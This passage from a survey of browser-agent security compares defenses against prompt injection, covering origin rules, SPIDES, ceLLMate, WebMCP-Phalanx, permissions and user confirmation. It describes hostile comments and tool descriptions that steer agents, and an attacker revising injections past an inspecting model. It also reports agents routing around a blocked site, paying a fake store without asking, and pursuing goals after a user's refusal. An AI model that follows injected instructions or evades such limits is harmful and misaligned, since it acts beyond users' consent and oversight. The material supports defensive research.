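| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 67% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 82% | 93% | 73% |

The attack success rates are high because, in 50 of the 56 attacks, the test carried out the attacker's chosen actions once the attacker's instruction reached the main model, whether or not the model would have obeyed it. The rates therefore measure what a fooled agent can do, as in Iqbal's tests. Many of the attacks were also of kinds that SOPGuard was not designed to stop.

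For three of the models, SPIDES reduced the share of tasks completed by 5 to 11 percentage points. This seems a modest loss, given that SPIDES stopped every attack. The two Opus models did as well or better with SPIDES, partly because it hid passwords and other sensitive attachments that would otherwise have triggered the provider's safety filters. Any improvement probably reflects how the filters behave more than a general benefit of SPIDES.

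Users would also notice some extra cost and interruptions. SPIDES prompted for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers estimate that a task cost between $0.37 and $1.42, roughly twice as much as without a defense. Their tests assumed a user who could always tell a safe request from an unsafe one, but real users will make mistakes.

The larger obstacle is that SPIDES needs websites to provide labels. The researchers compare these to the accessibility information that many sites already supply for screen readers, and think the work would be manageable. They may be right, but site owners also need a reason to do it. Until a site has labels, adding it to the trusted list could be risky, because SPIDES treats unlabeled elements on a trusted site as trusted and public. An unlabeled review could give the agent instructions, and an unlabeled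 card number would have no protection.

Even with correct labels, SPIDES can't allow one person to receive an email and block another if both use the same webmail site, because it identifies readers by origin. It also works only with agents that read a page's text and structure, not with those that rely on screenshots. *ceLLMate* (2025) instead checks the individual web requests that the agent's actions produce.

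### A recipe and a shopping basket

These rules behave differently when, for example, a user asks an agent to read a lasagna recipe on a cooking site and add the ingredients to their basket at an online supermarket where they are already signed in. The recipe page also has reader comments. Parker uses almost the same task to explain why agents have to work across sites.

| Rule | What happens to the task | Main remaining risk |
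|---|---|---|
| Ordinary same-origin policy | It goes ahead, because the policy doesn't cover what the agent copies | A hostile comment could direct the agent to any site the user is signed in to |
| Heule and colleagues' proposal | It goes ahead if the user selects the ingredients and shares them | The selected text could itself contain an instruction |
| Trail of Bits' rule | The agent reads the recipe and then can't contact the supermarket | Misuse of the cooking site itself |
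| SOPGuard | It goes ahead after the user approves the transfer | The user may approve without checking, and some harmful clicks don't trigger a question |
| Agent Origin Sets, full design | It goes ahead, with the cooking site read-only and the supermarket read-writable | A hostile comment could affect what the agent does at the supermarket |
| SPIDES, with a labeled and trusted cooking site | It goes ahead, and the comments stay hidden | The site's operator could label something wrongly |
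| SPIDES, with any other cooking site | It probably needs approvals at the supermarket | The user may approve a harmful action |

The full version of Agent Origin Sets probably offers the best balance for this task with today's websites. Suppose a hostile comment tells the agent to post the user's home address, which it can see in their supermarket account. The agent can't type on the cooking site, and it can't go to an unrelated site unless the gating function approves. With only a read-writable set, Chrome could still limit where the agent clicks and types, but it couldn't mark the cooking site as read-only.

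The comment could still contain instructions to add six bottles of expensive truffle oil or change the delivery address, and the agent could follow them because it has permission to act at the supermarket. Chrome's agent is supposed to pause before a purchase, which gives the user a chance to notice the oil. The user is less likely to notice a changed address unless the confirmation shows it.

SPIDES handles the comment better if the cooking site has labeled it, because the main model then never sees the comment. If the site isn't on the user's list, SPIDES hides the recipe too. The agent can have the quarantined model extract the ingredients and can type them into the supermarket's search box without seeing them, because the recipe is public. But the agent will probably need to see the ingredients to choose the right products. Once it has seen them, every click at the supermarket needs the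 user's approval, and the user might find it quicker to do the shopping themselves.

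## Permissions declared in advance

Origin rules mostly restrict which sites an agent may use, not what it may do on them. An agent filling a supermarket basket from a recipe needs to search for products and add them, but the user's login also lets it change the delivery address, look through past orders and pay. Finer permissions could allow searching and adding and block the rest.

Extensions have had permissions since Chrome's 2009 design. Permissions limit the damage an attacker can do with an extension, but don't make the extension harder to attack. An attacker who takes over a dictionary extension with permission for one dictionary site can use that permission but can't read the user's email. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) points out that an attacker who compromises an extension also can't rewrite its manifest to gain more permissions.

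### What a manifest grants

*Analyzing the Dangers Posed by Chrome Extensions* (Bauer, Cai et al., 2014) describes two types of permission that an extension's manifest can request. API permissions give the extension's core access to browser functions, such as those for history or bookmarks. Host permissions are web address patterns that determine where the extension can run its scripts and which sites it can read. A pattern can match a single site or every site on the web.

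Some functions require both types of permission. For example, an extension with the cookies permission can read cookies only from sites its host permissions cover (Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024, *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions*).

In Chrome, an extension normally gets its permissions at installation and keeps them until the user removes it. Browsers also offer narrower arrangements:

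- A developer can make a permission optional. The manifest still has to list it, but the extension asks for it only when needed, and the user can refuse.
- The active-tab permission gives an extension access to the page the user is viewing after the user clicks on the extension. This access ends when the user closes the tab or goes to another site.
- Firefox treats all host permissions as optional for Manifest V3 extensions.
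- Chrome lets users restrict an installed extension so that it runs only when they click on it or only on the current site.

The active-tab permission suits an agent that summarizes the current page, but not one that opens other sites by itself, because the user would have to click again at each new site.

Some API permissions are extremely broad. According to Google's *Permissions list*, the debugger permission alone triggers a warning that the extension can read and change all the user's data on all websites. OpenAI's Codex extension may request this permission.

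### How much damage permissions prevented

Barth and colleagues found that 88% of the Firefox extensions they studied had more power than they needed. Chrome's permissions were meant to remove this excess, and Carlini and colleagues measured how well they worked in a 2012 review. They rated each of the 27 extensions with flaws in their cores by the worst access an attacker could have gained.

| Severity | What an attacker could have gained | Extensions |
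|---|---|---|
| None | No permissions | 15% |
| Low | Particular sites without sensitive data, or ways to annoy the user | 11% |
| Medium | Private data such as browsing history, or particular sites with financial or personal data | 30% |
| High | The contents of all websites | 44% |

Permissions therefore kept the worst flaw below high severity in 56% of these extensions. Without permissions, every flaw would have exposed all the powers the browser offers extensions.

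The benefit is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because the medium category is broad. The reviewers' example of a medium-severity flaw is access to all of Google's sites, which for many people would include their email. Only 26% of the extensions had no flaw above low severity.

The 27 extensions requested permissions slightly less often than the other 73, though the difference was not statistically significant. The reviewers had expected careless developers to ask for too many permissions as well, but developers who made serious security mistakes could still write a reasonable manifest. Carlini and colleagues concluded that permissions were worth having as a second line of defense, but not as the only defense.

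### Why so many extensions can read every site

Permissions limit damage only if developers request few of them. In December 2013, Bauer and colleagues found that 58.3% of the 1,000 most popular Chrome extensions could run on any website, as could 38.0% of all extensions in the store. Heule and colleagues surveyed the top 500 in 2015 and found that over 71% asked for such broad access.

Even an extension with permission for only a few sites could sometimes read others. Bauer and colleagues built one that read a user's eBay order history without permission for eBay. The permission system was meant to limit an extension to the sites in its manifest, but a page from one site can appear inside a page from another. Over 82% of the top 1,000 extensions had enough permissions for this attack, and 56% of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable to it. Like Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack on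 agents, this attack works only on sites that let other sites embed their pages.

Some extensions, such as ad blockers, need access to every site, but many others ask for permissions they don't use. Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, compared the permissions in 136,018 browser extensions from December 2019 with the functions their code called. Only 37.8% complied with least privilege, the principle that a program should have no more power than its job requires.

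Heule and colleagues blame this partly on the platform. Chrome's permissions were coarse, so even careful developers often had no narrower option. And if an update needed a new permission, Chrome disabled the extension until the user approved it, which gave developers a reason to ask for everything at the start.

Manifest V3 does not seem to have had much effect on the share of extensions that request broad access, though a figure for V3 extensions alone is hard to find. Google announced V3 in 2020, but fewer than 5% of extensions had moved to it before Google paused the transition in 2023, according to *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024). Of the 119,152 Chrome extensions that Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes counted, about half used V3 and 34% requested access to all web addresses, close to the 38.0% that Bauer and colleagues found in 2013.

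Figures from security companies differ widely. ExtensionAuditor's *We scanned 534k Chrome extensions* reports that only 11.3% of active extensions request access to all addresses. It may have counted different extensions or different parts of the manifest, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the share has fallen. LayerX's *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2026* (2026) covers extensions used in companies and rates the permissions of nearly 75% as high or critical on its own scale. Its figure is probably more relevant to an ordinary user's risk, since a store-wide count includes many extensions that almost nobody installs.

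Extensions also gain permissions over time. LayerX's *Browser Extension Security Report 2026* (2026) found that 34% of extensions had increased their permissions in the previous 12 months. So the prospect of a new approval prompt does not stop developers from asking for more.

### Whether a fixed list can fit an agent

A manifest looks like a poor match for a web agent even if its developer is careful:

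1. A developer can write a narrow manifest only by knowing in advance which sites and functions the program will need.
2. With an agent, that depends on what the user asks for each time.
3. A fixed list therefore either covers almost every site and limits little, or rules out most of what people want the agent to do.

The argument is convincing for host permissions. A user may ask a general-purpose agent to book a dentist and then compare tents, so its developer can't list the sites it will need beforehand. *ceLLMate* similarly argues that a browser agent has no developer in the usual sense to write its policy, only a user describing a task.

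This argument is less convincing for API permissions. Hardly any web tasks require the camera or the user's bookmarks, so a developer can leave those permissions out whatever the user might ask for. For instance, Weizman's extension could have exploited less if Chrome's assistant had not had camera access.

A fixed list of permissions can also work for a specialized agent such as WebPilot, whose narrow abilities left little for a forged request to exploit. But WebPilot does too little for people who want an agent to run their errands.

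Changing who sets the permissions doesn't solve the problem if the choices are still fixed. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) considers OAuth, a common standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another. The service that holds the account defines the available permissions. If a user wants an agent to pay one bill, the bank can only ask whether to let the agent make transfers. The user has to grant much more access than the task needs or give up on the task.

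### Permissions worked out for each task

The natural reply is to derive a narrow set of permissions from each request, since even a capable or deceptive agent can't misuse a credential it never received. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make per-request permissions practical for the first time. Companies usually give employees permissions by role, because nobody could reset a person's access before every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can work out the permissions each task needs when someone assigns it.

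*Beyond OAuth* proposes treating the user's request as the authorization. A server would accept the operations involved in faithfully carrying out the request, and the user would be asked about any others. If the user asked an agent to pay a bill, the payment would need no separate permission, but a transfer to anyone else would.

*AC4A* (2026) attaches permissions to pieces of data. A user can let an agent read their calendar for June 2026 but no other month. When the agent uses a browser, AC4A hides the calendar until the user grants that permission, and it similarly blocks the user's credit card details during a flight booking. For every site, someone must prepare a configuration file that records which permission each part of the page requires.

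A task may also have no single narrowest set of permissions. Suppose a user wants a colleague to see a document. An agent could do this with permission either to change the document's sharing settings or to email a copy, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that the choice between such sets affects security and that no standard rule settles it. It recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions. This is sensible for important tasks, but it gives the user another decision to make.

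### How ceLLMate checks web requests

ceLLMate is the most developed of these systems for browser agents. Like the system that Foerster and colleagues built, it has to deal with clicks that have no fixed meaning. Restricting where an agent can go is also harder than it looks. When the researchers blocked an agent from opening the site Hacker News directly, the agent searched for the site and clicked on the result.

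ceLLMate therefore ignores the clicks and checks the HTTP requests they produce, which are the messages a browser sends to a website's server. To place an order, a shop's page has to send a particular request, whichever button the agent pressed. The system works like this:

1. A website publishes an "agent sitemap", a list that matches its HTTP requests to actions such as viewing the cart, changing the cart or placing an order.
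2. The site's developers, or a third party the user trusts, write policies for these actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it or allow it on a condition, such as a total of no more than a set amount.
3. When the user describes a task, a language model predicts which sites it requires. For each site, the model then picks the smallest sufficient set of policies and fills in details such as a $50 limit.
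4. The user reviews the policies and can change them. After that, they stay fixed for the session unless the user updates them.
5. A Chrome extension checks every HTTP request from the agent's browser session and blocks those that the policies don't permit.

The model that picks the policies receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions. A hostile page can't influence the choice, because the agent hasn't visited any pages yet.

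For the recipe task, the supermarket's policies could let the agent search for products and change the basket, but not change the delivery address or pay. A hostile comment could still get the agent to add the truffle oil. But if the comment contained an instruction to change the delivery address, ceLLMate would block the agent's request even if the agent were fooled.

An agent with permission to spend up to $50 could place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders and allow only one. Because ceLLMate reads some totals from the page itself, it makes the agent wait for the page to update before acting again.

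### How well ceLLMate works

The researchers tested policy selection on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and software-project websites. They tested the choice of values, such as price limits, only on the tasks that needed them.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: correct policies (149 tasks) | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Travel: correct policies (36 tasks) | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
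| Software projects: correct policies (24 tasks) | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Shopping: correct policies and values (32 tasks) | 84.4% | 81.3% | 96.9% |

These models are about a year old, and current ones would probably do better. But the researchers had rewritten the tasks to name the website and include realistic limits, and real requests are often vaguer. Each task also involved only one site, and tasks across several sites would give the model more chances to make a mistake.

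One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart, and others allowed actions that the task didn't need. Some left out a necessary policy, which would make the task fail. Allowing too much is the more dangerous mistake, but the agent still has far less power than it would in an ordinary logged-in session.

To test enforcement, the researchers wrote scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue and upvote it, so the policies allowed only reading and writing issues. The scripts attempted 12 attacks, including stealing access tokens and deleting projects, and ceLLMate blocked them all.

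This shows that the checks work, but the researchers chose attacks that required forbidden actions. They left out attacks in the same benchmark in which the agent posts phishing or harassment on Reddit, because posting a comment is a legitimate action there. ceLLMate doesn't examine what a comment contains or track where its text came from, so an agent with permission to comment on GitLab issues could put private information in a comment.

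Checking requests slowed page loading by 7.25% with 100 sitemap entries and by 15% with 300. The 15% slowdown added about two seconds to the researchers' test of 11 page visits. Users would hardly notice the delay, because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model.

ceLLMate's handling of least privilege has a gap. It requires a site's policies to form a partial order, meaning an arrangement in which some policies include others, so that the model can find the narrowest. But a partial order can contain two policies that are both sufficient when neither includes the other, as with the shared document. Policy authors would need a stricter arrangement, or the model would have to choose without a rule.

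### What ceLLMate asks of websites and users

The main obstacle is getting websites to publish sitemaps and policies. A sitemap has to list every action that matters for security, and developers have to update it when the site changes. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions and compared the effort to documenting an API, the interface a service offers to other programs. If a sitemap leaves out an action, only the agent's existing protections guard against misuse of that action.

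The researchers think sites have good reason to cooperate, since they want to protect their users and already publish similar files, such as instructions for search engines. Outsiders could also write the policies, much as volunteers maintain the filter lists that ad blockers use. This would help with a few hundred popular sites but probably not with a local dentist's booking page. ceLLMate is still more realistic here than SPIDES, which needs a label for every element on a page, including each new comment.

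Some sites send live updates over WebSockets, a type of connection that ceLLMate doesn't check. The messages are often in formats specific to each site, so a general check would be hard to build.

Users also have to give more precise instructions. ceLLMate grants no permissions for "Buy a coffee maker" because the instruction doesn't name a website. This is safe, but many people want an agent so that it can find the right shop for them.

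ceLLMate is itself an extension, so a hostile extension that interferes with web requests could undermine it. The researchers set this threat aside, saying that a user with such an extension has bigger problems than prompt injection. But the attacks through claude.ai showed that a hostile extension with narrow access can gain a great deal from an agent, so ceLLMate's checks would be better built into the browser.

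### Tools that websites declare

Websites could offer agents a list of actions to use instead of clicking. WebMCP, a standard under development at W3C, lets a web page register tools that an agent can call. A shop might register one tool for searching and another for placing an order. Each tool has a name, a description and an input format. An agent scaffold could then permit the search tool and block the ordering tool without guessing what a click will do.

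A list of tools limits the agent only if it can't also click the website's ordinary order button. The list also differs from a manifest because the browser enforces an extension's manifest, while a tool's definition is only the website's own description of what the tool does.

Google warns agent developers that hostile sites can hide instructions in tool names and descriptions, and that an honest site's tool may return text written by strangers. A tool's definition can include hints that the tool only reads data or that its output may be untrustworthy. Google advises developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its definition clearly marks it as read-only. This is a good default, but a malicious site can falsely label its tool read-only.

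A site's own tools may not be safe from other scripts on its pages either. Online shops often load advertising and analytics scripts from outside companies, and the browser treats these as part of the shop's origin. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that any of these scripts could remove the shop's tools or replace them with its own. The draft standard treated all scripts on an origin as equally trustworthy.

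WebMCP-Phalanx adds an ownership check. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives the script a credential that other scripts can't forge. A script has to present this credential to remove or replace the tool. In tests on the June 2026 draft, attacks that removed or overwrote another script's tools succeeded in all 20 runs without the check and in none with it.

The check proves that the script changing a tool is the one that registered it, but not that the script is trustworthy. A malicious advertising script can still register its own tool and get a valid credential, and it can claim a useful name before the shop does. Browsers can't currently distinguish between scripts on the same origin reliably enough to prevent this. Lee, Chang and colleagues recommend that browsers record which script registered each tool and that sites declare which scripts they trust.

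Ownership labels did not stop hostile instructions in tool descriptions, which succeeded in 69 of 80 runs with no defense and 71 of 80 with labels alone. Adding a quarantined model to inspect each description reduced this to zero. But an attacker who knew the inspecting model's instructions and could revise failed attempts got past it with 15 of 16 attacks, usually after a single revision. The ownership check is therefore more dependable than the inspecting model, though it solves a narrower problem.

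The tests also showed that removing a tool doesn't undo its influence. A malicious tool on one page contained text instructing the agent to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool at that point cut the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the text was still in the agent's history. The rate fell to zero when the system also marked that text as untrusted. A per-task permission system has the same problem if the agent remembers one task while working on the next.

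WebMCP-Phalanx is a prototype that runs as JavaScript in the page and imitates what a browser would do. The ownership check would have to be part of the browser to be fully secure.

Adoption may also be slow. The ceLLMate paper says most sites are unlikely to offer tools to agents soon, and notes that it took about two decades for a majority of sites to adopt encrypted connections. Sites could easily be as slow to adopt the paper's own sitemaps.

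### A browser profile without the user's logins

People can limit an agent without waiting for websites to cooperate. They can follow Trail of Bits' advice to keep it away from their logins, for example by running it in a separate browser profile.

This matters most for agents that drive a browser from outside, which have no manifest. They usually connect to Chrome through its debugging protocol. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by a developer of Chrome's debugging tools for agents, explains that this protocol was designed for trusted programs. Any program that connects can read all cookies, see every open tab and run code in any page.

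Since version 136, Chrome has refused connections through its remote debugging port to the user's default profile. A program that uses the port has to start a separate copy of Chrome with its own data folder, cookies, passwords, history and encryption key. Newer versions also let an agent connect to the default profile, but only if the user turns this on and approves each connection.

Developers can create several "browser contexts" inside one copy of Chrome, each with its own cookies, much like private windows. The post warns that these contexts are not a security boundary, because a program with debugging access can reach all of them.

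An agent with an empty profile can't do anything that requires an account. It can compare tents or look up opening hours, but it can't reorder groceries or answer email. Benchmarks tend to hide this limitation. The ceLLMate paper reports that earlier tests of browser agents consisted mostly of read-only tasks without a login, while people also want agents to place orders and change settings.

One compromise is for the user to sign in only to the accounts that a task needs. The logins work like a short list of host permissions, which the user chooses for each task without any help from the website. For the recipe task, the user would sign in only to the supermarket.

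The agent would still have full use of the supermarket account, including the saved address and payment card. Unless the user signed out after each task, logins would also build up in the profile, and a fooled agent could eventually reach almost as much as in the user's normal profile. Starting with a fresh profile every time avoids this buildup, but the user has to sign in again for each task.

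## User consent and proof that the user acted

Signing in by hand before each task is tedious, but it shows that a person was present and chose to give the agent access. Most systems instead rely on a click on an "Allow" button. They treat the click as evidence of informed consent, meaning that the user understood and agreed to what would happen, and as proof of action, meaning that the click came from the user and not from a web page or another program.

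User consent and proof that the user acted can each exist without the other. *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (2020) describes a browser game that got people to click "Allow" on a real request for camera access. The players made the clicks themselves, but some didn't recognize the permission dialog. Conversely, a user who asks an agent to order a particular coffee maker, knowing its exact price, has agreed to the purchase, but the agent makes the click that places the order.

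### What people understand at installation

Chrome asks for consent to an extension's permissions mainly when the user installs it. Android once did the same for apps, and Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether its permission warnings worked in *Android Permissions* (2012). They surveyed 308 Android users online, showing each person three of 11 warnings and asking what each permission would let an app do. They also watched and interviewed 25 people in a lab as they installed apps on their own phones.

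In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three questions correctly, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. Even the researchers initially had the wrong answer to their question about the camera, because they did not yet know that any app could view the phone's photos without permission.

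People's accounts of their caution also seem unreliable. Most survey respondents said they had rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a time they had canceled an installation for this reason.

*Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 353 people who used extensions. Only 34.8% recalled seeing a permission dialog like Chrome's. The researchers asked whether an extension could do things such as replace advertisements or read passwords, then showed a dialog and asked again. On a scale from −5 to 5, the median score rose only from 2 to 3.

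The wording of the dialog affected how well people scored. Those who saw Chrome's dialog scored 2.6 on average, and those who saw Safari's scored 1.29, which was below the average of 1.69 before anyone had seen a dialog. Safari's dialog mentioned passwords and credit cards, but it described only what the extension could read. Four of the five scored questions were about changing or blocking something, which may explain the low score.

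Although 85% of the participants used an ad blocker, 40% thought that an ad blocker couldn't read their passwords and about half didn't know whether it could. Ad blockers usually can, because they have permission to read every page. The participants were young and many had a background in computer science, so the general public probably knows less.

Extensions can have some powers without any warning to the user. For the student project *Security Analysis of Chrome Extensions*, Chipman, Ivonchyk and colleagues (2016) built an extension that could keep closing all of the user's tabs, although Chrome told users that it required no special permissions.

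### When Chrome asks again

An update can give an extension powers that the user never agreed to. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that Chrome keeps a record of every permission the user has granted an extension and not revoked. When an update arrives, Chrome compares the warnings for the new version with those for the permissions on record. If the update adds a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts.

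Chrome does not ask again in these cases:

- The new permission has no warning, because Chrome considers it relatively harmless.
- A permission the user has already granted covers the new one. For example, access to all of Google's sites covers access to Google Maps.
- The user granted the permission to an earlier version. An extension can drop a permission in one update and take it back in another.

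Asking users for consent again can hurt developers. Idrees (2025) complained in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* that a small bug fix could disable an extension for thousands of users. A reply pointed out that the update had added access to a new address that refers to the user's own computer.

Chrome asks the user for consent again only when an extension's declared permissions grow. This rule makes sense for extensions, but it is much less useful for a web agent, whose permissions usually cover nearly every site from the start. The agent can go from reading recipes to sending email without new permissions, so Chrome doesn't ask the user again.

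### The Google Voice case

Carlini and colleagues found that Google's own Google Voice extension lacked adequate proof that the user had acted. The extension turned phone numbers on web pages into links. When the user clicked a number, the extension added a confirmation box to the page and placed the call once the user confirmed.

But extensions could not distinguish a user's click from one generated by the page's code. A malicious page could fake the clicks on the number and the confirmation, and the extension would place a call from the user's account. Isolated worlds could not prevent this, because the page could click the extension's buttons without access to its code.

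The reviewers thought the risk was small for extensions. Only 17 of the 100 they studied responded to clicks on page elements, mostly through simple buttons that changed the display, and only Google Voice was vulnerable. The risk is greater when a button starts an agent, as when fake clicks on claude.ai could start tasks in Claude's extension.

Google had included a confirmation, but it gave no protection because the page could click it as easily as the original link. A confirmation must appear where the page cannot reach it, such as in the browser's own window or an extension's side panel. It must also be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that controls the whole screen might otherwise approve its own request.

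Even a well-placed confirmation doesn't guarantee consent. The camera request in the game experiment was a real browser dialog, but the game still tricked people into clicking it. A short delay that Chrome had added as a precaution reduced the chance of fooling people by 52%. It gave 21 participants time to become suspicious, and 14 of them stopped playing as soon as they saw the dialog.

### When the agent does the clicking

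Iqbal points out that web security relies on a person taking each action. Browsers allow some operations, such as opening pop-ups, only when the user has just interacted with the page. They ask the user before a site can use the camera or location, and they show the site's address so that the user can check it. When an agent drives the browser, the browser treats the agent's clicks as the user's, and the user may not be looking at the address.

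Iqbal cites a test in which researchers told the Comet agent to order an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart store. Sometimes it entered the user's stored address and card number and paid within seconds, without asking the user. A person might also have fallen for the fake store, but would have had a chance to notice something wrong before paying.

Agent developers therefore have to decide when to bring the user back in. Parker describes three occasions when Chrome's agent asks for confirmation:

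- Before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Chrome checks the address against a fixed list.
- Before Chrome signs in to a site with the user's password manager. The model has no direct access to the saved passwords.
- Before it completes a purchase, makes a payment, sends a message or takes another consequential action.

The third is the least certain because Chrome must first detect that a click will have serious consequences. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and that Google is still working on unusual cases.

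When the agent does pause, it either asks for permission or asks the user to complete the step. Having the user complete the step is safer for a purchase because they make the final click on the real page, where they can see what is in the basket. The shop also gets a click that came from its customer. Chrome also shows a log of the agent's steps, and the user can stop the agent or take over at any time.

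### Modes that act without asking

Many agents let users reduce or turn off confirmations. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In Auto mode, it reviews its own actions, blocks those it considers unsafe and asks the user when necessary. In Skip mode, which Anthropic used to call "Act without asking", Claude doesn't ask and nothing checks its actions automatically.

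According to Anthropic, the extension's side panel starts in Auto mode, so a user who never changes the setting has agreed to let software make most of the decisions. That may be reasonable, but it is much broader consent than approving a particular action.

The best figures on how people use such modes come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the agent's commands.

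Some people accept these risks because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). The study found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported mishaps with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt might show a short command that runs a script without showing what the script does.

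### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time.

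Fatigue seems to explain only part of the problem, since people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the classifier would probably still do better than people under more realistic conditions.

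Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own modes, and those who chose Auto mode may do different kinds of work.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested users and tasks closer to those of a web agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

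Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved every action. In the second, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. In the third, participants set rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each type of action, forbid it or have the agent ask first.

| Design | Average prompts | Average time spent on approvals and rules | Unrequested actions blocked |
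|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Model review | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved about two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Writing rules may have made them feel safer than they were, though the study doesn't establish why they approved more. Recruitment may also explain some of the difference, because Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment ended.

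Surprisingly, model review reduced the number of prompts without improving people's decisions. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants and removed eight prompts for legitimate ones. Participants with fewer prompts approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among those who had to approve everything. The study took about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether fatigue would make frequent prompts much less effective after weeks of use.

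### Few confirmations or many

These studies give a reason to ask less often, but they don't show that people will be careful whenever an agent asks. Frequent prompts can catch small departures from the task that a single check at the end would miss. But they also make an agent less useful, and people who find them annoying may turn them off.

Agents can prompt users less often by asking them to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of the 15 commercial systems with approval prompts asked about individual commands or calls. Some asked less often. The coding agent Devin asks users to approve a plan and later the finished changes, while Codex asks when an operation would leave its restricted environment.

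Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they seem to engage more with plans. Many of those rejections may be about the plan's quality rather than its safety. A plan also can't protect the user from a hostile page the agent reads later, unless the surrounding code restricts the agent to what the user approved.

An agent may keep pursuing the same goal after the user refuses one of its requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. This is helpful if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the goal.

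For most web tasks, it seems better to ask the user to confirm only actions that can't be undone. But an irreversible action can look minor. Iqbal's system treats sending a web request as irreversible. It treats typing into another company's frame the same way, because that company can read the text immediately. Submitting a form could do almost anything, so the system classifies its consequences as undetermined.

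If an agent asked about every step that might reveal information, the user would again face frequent prompts. Code that limits where data can go should handle most of these cases, leaving the user to confirm purchases, messages, deletions and changes to who can access an account or file. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action.

For the supermarket order, the agent scaffold should fill in the confirmation from the order itself, not from the model's summary, because a model that has followed instructions in a hostile comment might leave out the changed address.

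## Store review and malicious extensions

Most users can't check what an extension's code does, so they rely on the store when they install one. Google and other store operators review extensions before publishing them. These reviews have to account for malicious developers, a threat that isolated worlds and privilege separation mostly don't address.

### What Chrome's design assumed about authors

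*Chrome Extensions*, presented by Liu, Zhang and colleagues at the computer security conference NDSS in 2012, criticized Chrome's design for protecting users only if the extensions themselves are trustworthy. The store already had about 10,000 extensions from many developers, and the researchers doubted that anyone could ensure that all of them were safe.

The earlier defenses mostly don't protect users from a hostile extension author. Isolated worlds, for example, protect the extension from the page, but not the page from the extension. Privilege separation helps only if the core refuses improper requests from the content script, and a hostile author writes both. Site isolation doesn't help much either, because a content script can pass what it reads to the core, which can send it elsewhere.

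Permissions still help, because the browser enforces them no matter who wrote the extension. But 19 of the 30 most popular extensions in May 2011 could access every website, so a hostile extension could ask for the same access without looking unusual.

To show what this allowed, Liu, Zhang and colleagues built an extension that sent spam from the user's webmail account, helped flood a website with requests and collected a bank password. It did this without exploiting a browser bug.

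They proposed separating permission to read a site from permission to contact it. A translation extension has to read every page but needs to contact only its own translation service. They also wanted the browser to mark parts of a page by how sensitive they are, with password fields ranked most sensitive. A content script without the right permission would read asterisks instead of the password.

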